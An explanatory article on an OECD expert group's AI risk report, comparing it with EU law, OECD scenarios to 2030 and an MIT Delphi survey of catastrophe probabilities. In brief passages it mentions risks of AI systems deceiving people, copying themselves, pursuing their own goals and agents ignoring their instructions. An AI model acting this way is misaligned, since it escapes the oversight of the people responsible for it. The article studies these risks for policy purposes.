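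The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination alone. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could therefore use it, but an applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on other law. At least on liability, the EU has in effect chosen wider law over the AI-specific rules that the members argued about.

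Red lines have advanced furthest. The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The banned practices include social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, but the Act's prohibitions don't limit how capable a system may become. Some campaigners want more, and in a small survey of civil society published by Renaissance Numérique (2025), the measures respondents agreed on most strongly included binding red lines for "high-risk or uncontrollable" systems and mandatory independent audits.

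Disclosure has grown through both voluntary and binding schemes. On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report on how they manage AI risks, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The framework supports the Hiroshima code, and the OECD describes it on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page as a way to make companies' safety measures more transparent and easier to compare. By September 2025 enough companies had responded for the OECD to publish a paper on their answers. Participation is voluntary, and companies with little to report have less reason to take part.

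The binding rules again come from the EU. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

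The OECD has also written due diligence guidance for companies involved in AI. According to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, it covers suppliers of hardware and digital infrastructure as well as developers and users. It therefore reaches some of the computing providers that members had said most rules left out. OECD Watch, a civil society network, criticises the guidance for not listing and illustrating the wide range of harms AI can cause, which would help companies know what to look for.

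International cooperation has produced more appeals than commitments. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that campaigners presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The campaigners warned that meaningful human control of AI would become increasingly difficult and urged governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December that year, governments had not done so.

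## How was the report received, and what followed it?

The report drew a small public response, most of it summary. The legal-news service DataGuidance ran a short notice, and the marketing trade site PPC Land summarized the report at greater length. The most visible official use has been by the OECD itself, which repeated a softened version of the policy actions in a 2025 paper. Substantive published criticism is scarce. The sharpest objections on record are those that members of the expert group raised about their own survey in 2023, more than a year before the report came out.

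*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the MIT survey of 272 experts, addresses the same problem but does not cite the expert group's report, which had come out some 19 months earlier. Saeri and colleagues wrote that there had been "limited attempts to systematically prioritize risks", and their 54 references include an OECD paper on reporting AI incidents. One omission is weak evidence that the report had little influence, and officials can use a paper without citing it. Still, the report's influence is easier to trace in what the expert group did next than in what outsiders wrote.

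### Forecasts and thresholds

The OECD's foresight staff next tried to estimate the probabilities that the importance ratings had not shown, in an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. According to the OECD's summary of the June 2024 meeting, they planned to collect forecasts about the benefits and risks the group had identified and compare the experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people who may know little about AI but have a good record of predicting events. Members were due to receive invitations that July.

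A big advantage of forecasts over importance ratings is that events can prove a forecast wrong. If someone gives ten events a 70 per cent chance each and only two happen, that person was overconfident. The OECD had not used the method before and treated the exercise as an experiment. Its summaries of the group's next two meetings, in November 2024 and March 2025, do not mention any results.

Another project dealt with the thresholds at which developers of advanced AI systems take on extra duties. Many are based on computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Members had suggested the topic in June 2024, when outside experts were already calling such figures arbitrary. The OECD then surveyed 166 people from its wider network of AI experts and received another 45 responses in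 a public consultation.

The OECD presented the preliminary results to the group in November 2024. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes called for different measures. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce. But they pointed to the lack of reliable ways to estimate risks or assess what a model can do, and disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

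In the discussion, some experts distinguished the size of a risk, which can be a matter of evidence, from how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement. An importance rating combines the two. Participants also compared thresholds with speed limits, which make sense because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. Danger may not rise with computing power in the same way, since a developer with a more efficient training method could build a more dangerous model while staying under the limit.

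### From a list to scenarios

At the same November meeting, the group heard three proposals for 2025, on AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and building safety into systems from the start. Members replied that their comparative advantage was in scenarios. By March 2025 the group had two projects, one on how AI capabilities might develop and one on agentic AI, which can act with some independence, for example by booking a flight or transferring money.

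The project on agentic AI began with the question of what the term covers. According to the OECD's summary, some experts argued that AI systems had always pursued objectives but could now act in more ways, such as sending emails or modifying files. One expert doubted that agentic AI was a coherent category. The first view is more useful to a regulator, who can restrict what a system has permission to do without settling whether it really has agency. Members also asked whether the user or the developer should be responsible for an agent that ignores its instructions, but the summary records no answer.

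Experts had a livelier argument about the scope of the capability project. The co-chairs proposed four levels, from a plateau to transformative advances, with 2035 as the target year. Several experts objected that the levels varied only in AI's capability, while the future would also depend on who controls the leading systems, how widely people adopt them and how governments respond. Others answered that scenarios with too many variables cannot be rigorous or comparable. The proposed compromise was to cover the technology first and its social setting later. Experts also questioned the choice of 2035, since major advances might arrive well before then.

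The result was Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper with four scenarios.

| Scenario | What leading AI does in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take a person hours, but not reliably | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
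| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take a month | General directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Collaboration where necessary |

Each scenario has two variants in which capabilities develop unevenly, including "forgetful AI" and "digital-only AI". These variants partly address the complaint about the straight line and resemble the "mediocre futures" that one member asked for in June 2024, in which a few abilities advance dramatically and the rest do not change. AGI and superintelligence appear as variants of the fourth scenario, so the OECD could describe both without settling the group's dispute over whether AGI is coming.

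A government can test a policy against scenarios, but not against a list of priorities. One example is a rule that a person must approve every important decision an AI system makes. If progress slows, the rule adds little work, because the systems depend on such reviews anyway. If progress continues, a system might do the equivalent of a month's work and deal with outsiders along the way, so a reviewer who saw only the finished product would miss most of the decisions. If progress accelerates, the reviewer may understand the work less well than the system does. The report's advice to manage risk throughout a system's life cycle is sound in all three cases, but it doesn't show when this rule would stop working.

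The same exercise can show which actions are worth taking in every scenario. Hiring technical staff into government is probably one. Retraining workers looks weaker, since it would help a lot in the second scenario but perhaps very little in the fourth. These are inferences, because the OECD paper is about capabilities and has no chapter on policy.

The published paper also gives no probabilities for its scenarios, although the plan in March 2025 had been to assess how likely each one was. The experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The caution is reasonable, but a finance ministry paying to prepare for a "plausible" scenario would want to know whether its chance was 5 per cent or 60 per cent. The paper's evidence also stops in October 2025, and leading systems have improved a great deal since. It is no longer realistic to expect AI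 in 2030 to look like AI in late 2025, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

### A second ranking, with probabilities

Saeri and colleagues did ask for probabilities. Their experts came from 37 countries, although 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. The 24 risks came from an MIT taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts estimated harm only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

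For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The *severity likelihood heatmap* from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines harm as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people, costs at least $100 billion or leads to global democratic collapse. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add any AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

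Four of the OECD's ten risks closely match risks that have published estimates for both cases. The last row shows the risk with the highest estimate of any.

| OECD priority risk | Nearest risk in the 2026 study | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
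| Race dynamics | Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| None | Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |

Of the five risks with the highest average severity in the 2026 study, three correspond to OECD priorities: weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and power centralisation. A fourth, false information, partly overlaps with the OECD's entry on disinformation, but the study uses it for accidental errors by AI systems and lists deliberate disinformation separately.

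The clearest difference is dangerous capabilities, a category that covers a system's ability to deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm then comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. In the OECD's list, those dangers are scattered across several entries or missing. The OECD's ten have no entry for biological and chemical weapons, which the 2026 study groups with cyberattacks, or for environmental harm. Even with safeguards, environmental harm kept a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, and inequality, which is on both lists, kept 11 per cent.

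The safeguards column is more useful for governments. The figure for race dynamics fell by ten percentage points and the figure for concentration of power by only seven, so the experts apparently expected ordinary measures to reduce race dynamics more. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, and that their design cannot distinguish this effect from a real difference in how easily the risks can be reduced. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

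None of these orderings is firm. The top five averages run from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, which is nearly a tie. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the order changed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent, and dangerous capabilities fell to fifth. Overreliance on AI was eighth by this measure and twentieth by severity. Since one panel's rankings varied this much with the question, it is not surprising that two panels surveyed more than two years apart differed.

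MIT's page on the study notes that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least that. These probabilities need careful interpretation, however, because the $100 billion threshold is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output and far lower than the threshold of a million deaths. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The Hypermind exercise was meant to compare the two groups.

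Adding the 18 risks together would also be wrong. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent and 10 per cent if they all depended on the same event. The risks overlap, so the combined chance, which the experts were never asked to estimate, probably lies in between.

### Why the two sets of scores do not convert

Comparing the OECD's importance ratings with these estimates cannot show who was right, because very different risks can have the same average severity. Suppose experts give one risk a 90 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and another a 60 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 40 per cent chance of minor harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates average severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability and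 adding the results. Both risks therefore average 1.4, although only the first could be catastrophic.

- First risk: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4
- Second risk: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

Both risks average 1.4, but only the first could kill a million people. A reader given only the average can't recover the probabilities it was calculated from. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from severe to catastrophic adds far more harm than the step from negligible to minor.

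Importance ratings are even harder to interpret, because each member of the OECD group decided privately how to combine a risk's size and probability. One might have multiplied the two, while another might have thought mainly about the worst case. The ratings also mix members' values with their beliefs about the future, so an 8 for importance doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. The two lists can be compared only by which risks appear on both.

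### What experts want and what they expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) offers a smaller counterpart to the OECD's policy actions. It reports a survey of 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts, conducted in two rounds in mid-2024. The survey was a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method used to find disagreements and options rather than to push the panel towards consensus. Respondents rated some statements for probability and desirability, and some policy options for importance.

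The European panel's main finding was a gap between what its members considered desirable and what they considered likely. Of those members, 86 per cent called strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only about a quarter thought them likely. Common global standards are also the OECD's answer to race dynamics. The OECD's actionability scores assumed political will, whereas the European panel was predicting what would happen, so only the panel's answers could reflect a lack of will.

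Respondents thought citizen participation was desirable, but put it last when they had to rank priorities for AI governance. The OECD's survey used ratings, so members could score everything highly and never had to rank the action on civil society against the others.

The panel supported the report on other points. Eighty per cent of the panel agreed that the EU should not keep relying on industry to regulate itself. The panel considered money and staff for enforcement the most important factor in keeping regulation up to date, much as the OECD's gap analysis had concluded.

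Experts in the 2026 Delphi study gave infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, comparatively little responsibility for addressing AI risks. But the European Delphi panel rated infrastructure and computing power as the most important stage for the EU to regulate, though by a tiny margin. Both views can be right, since regulating a company may be the easiest way to stop a problem it did little to cause. The European result is based on only 19 answers, just one of which came from industry.
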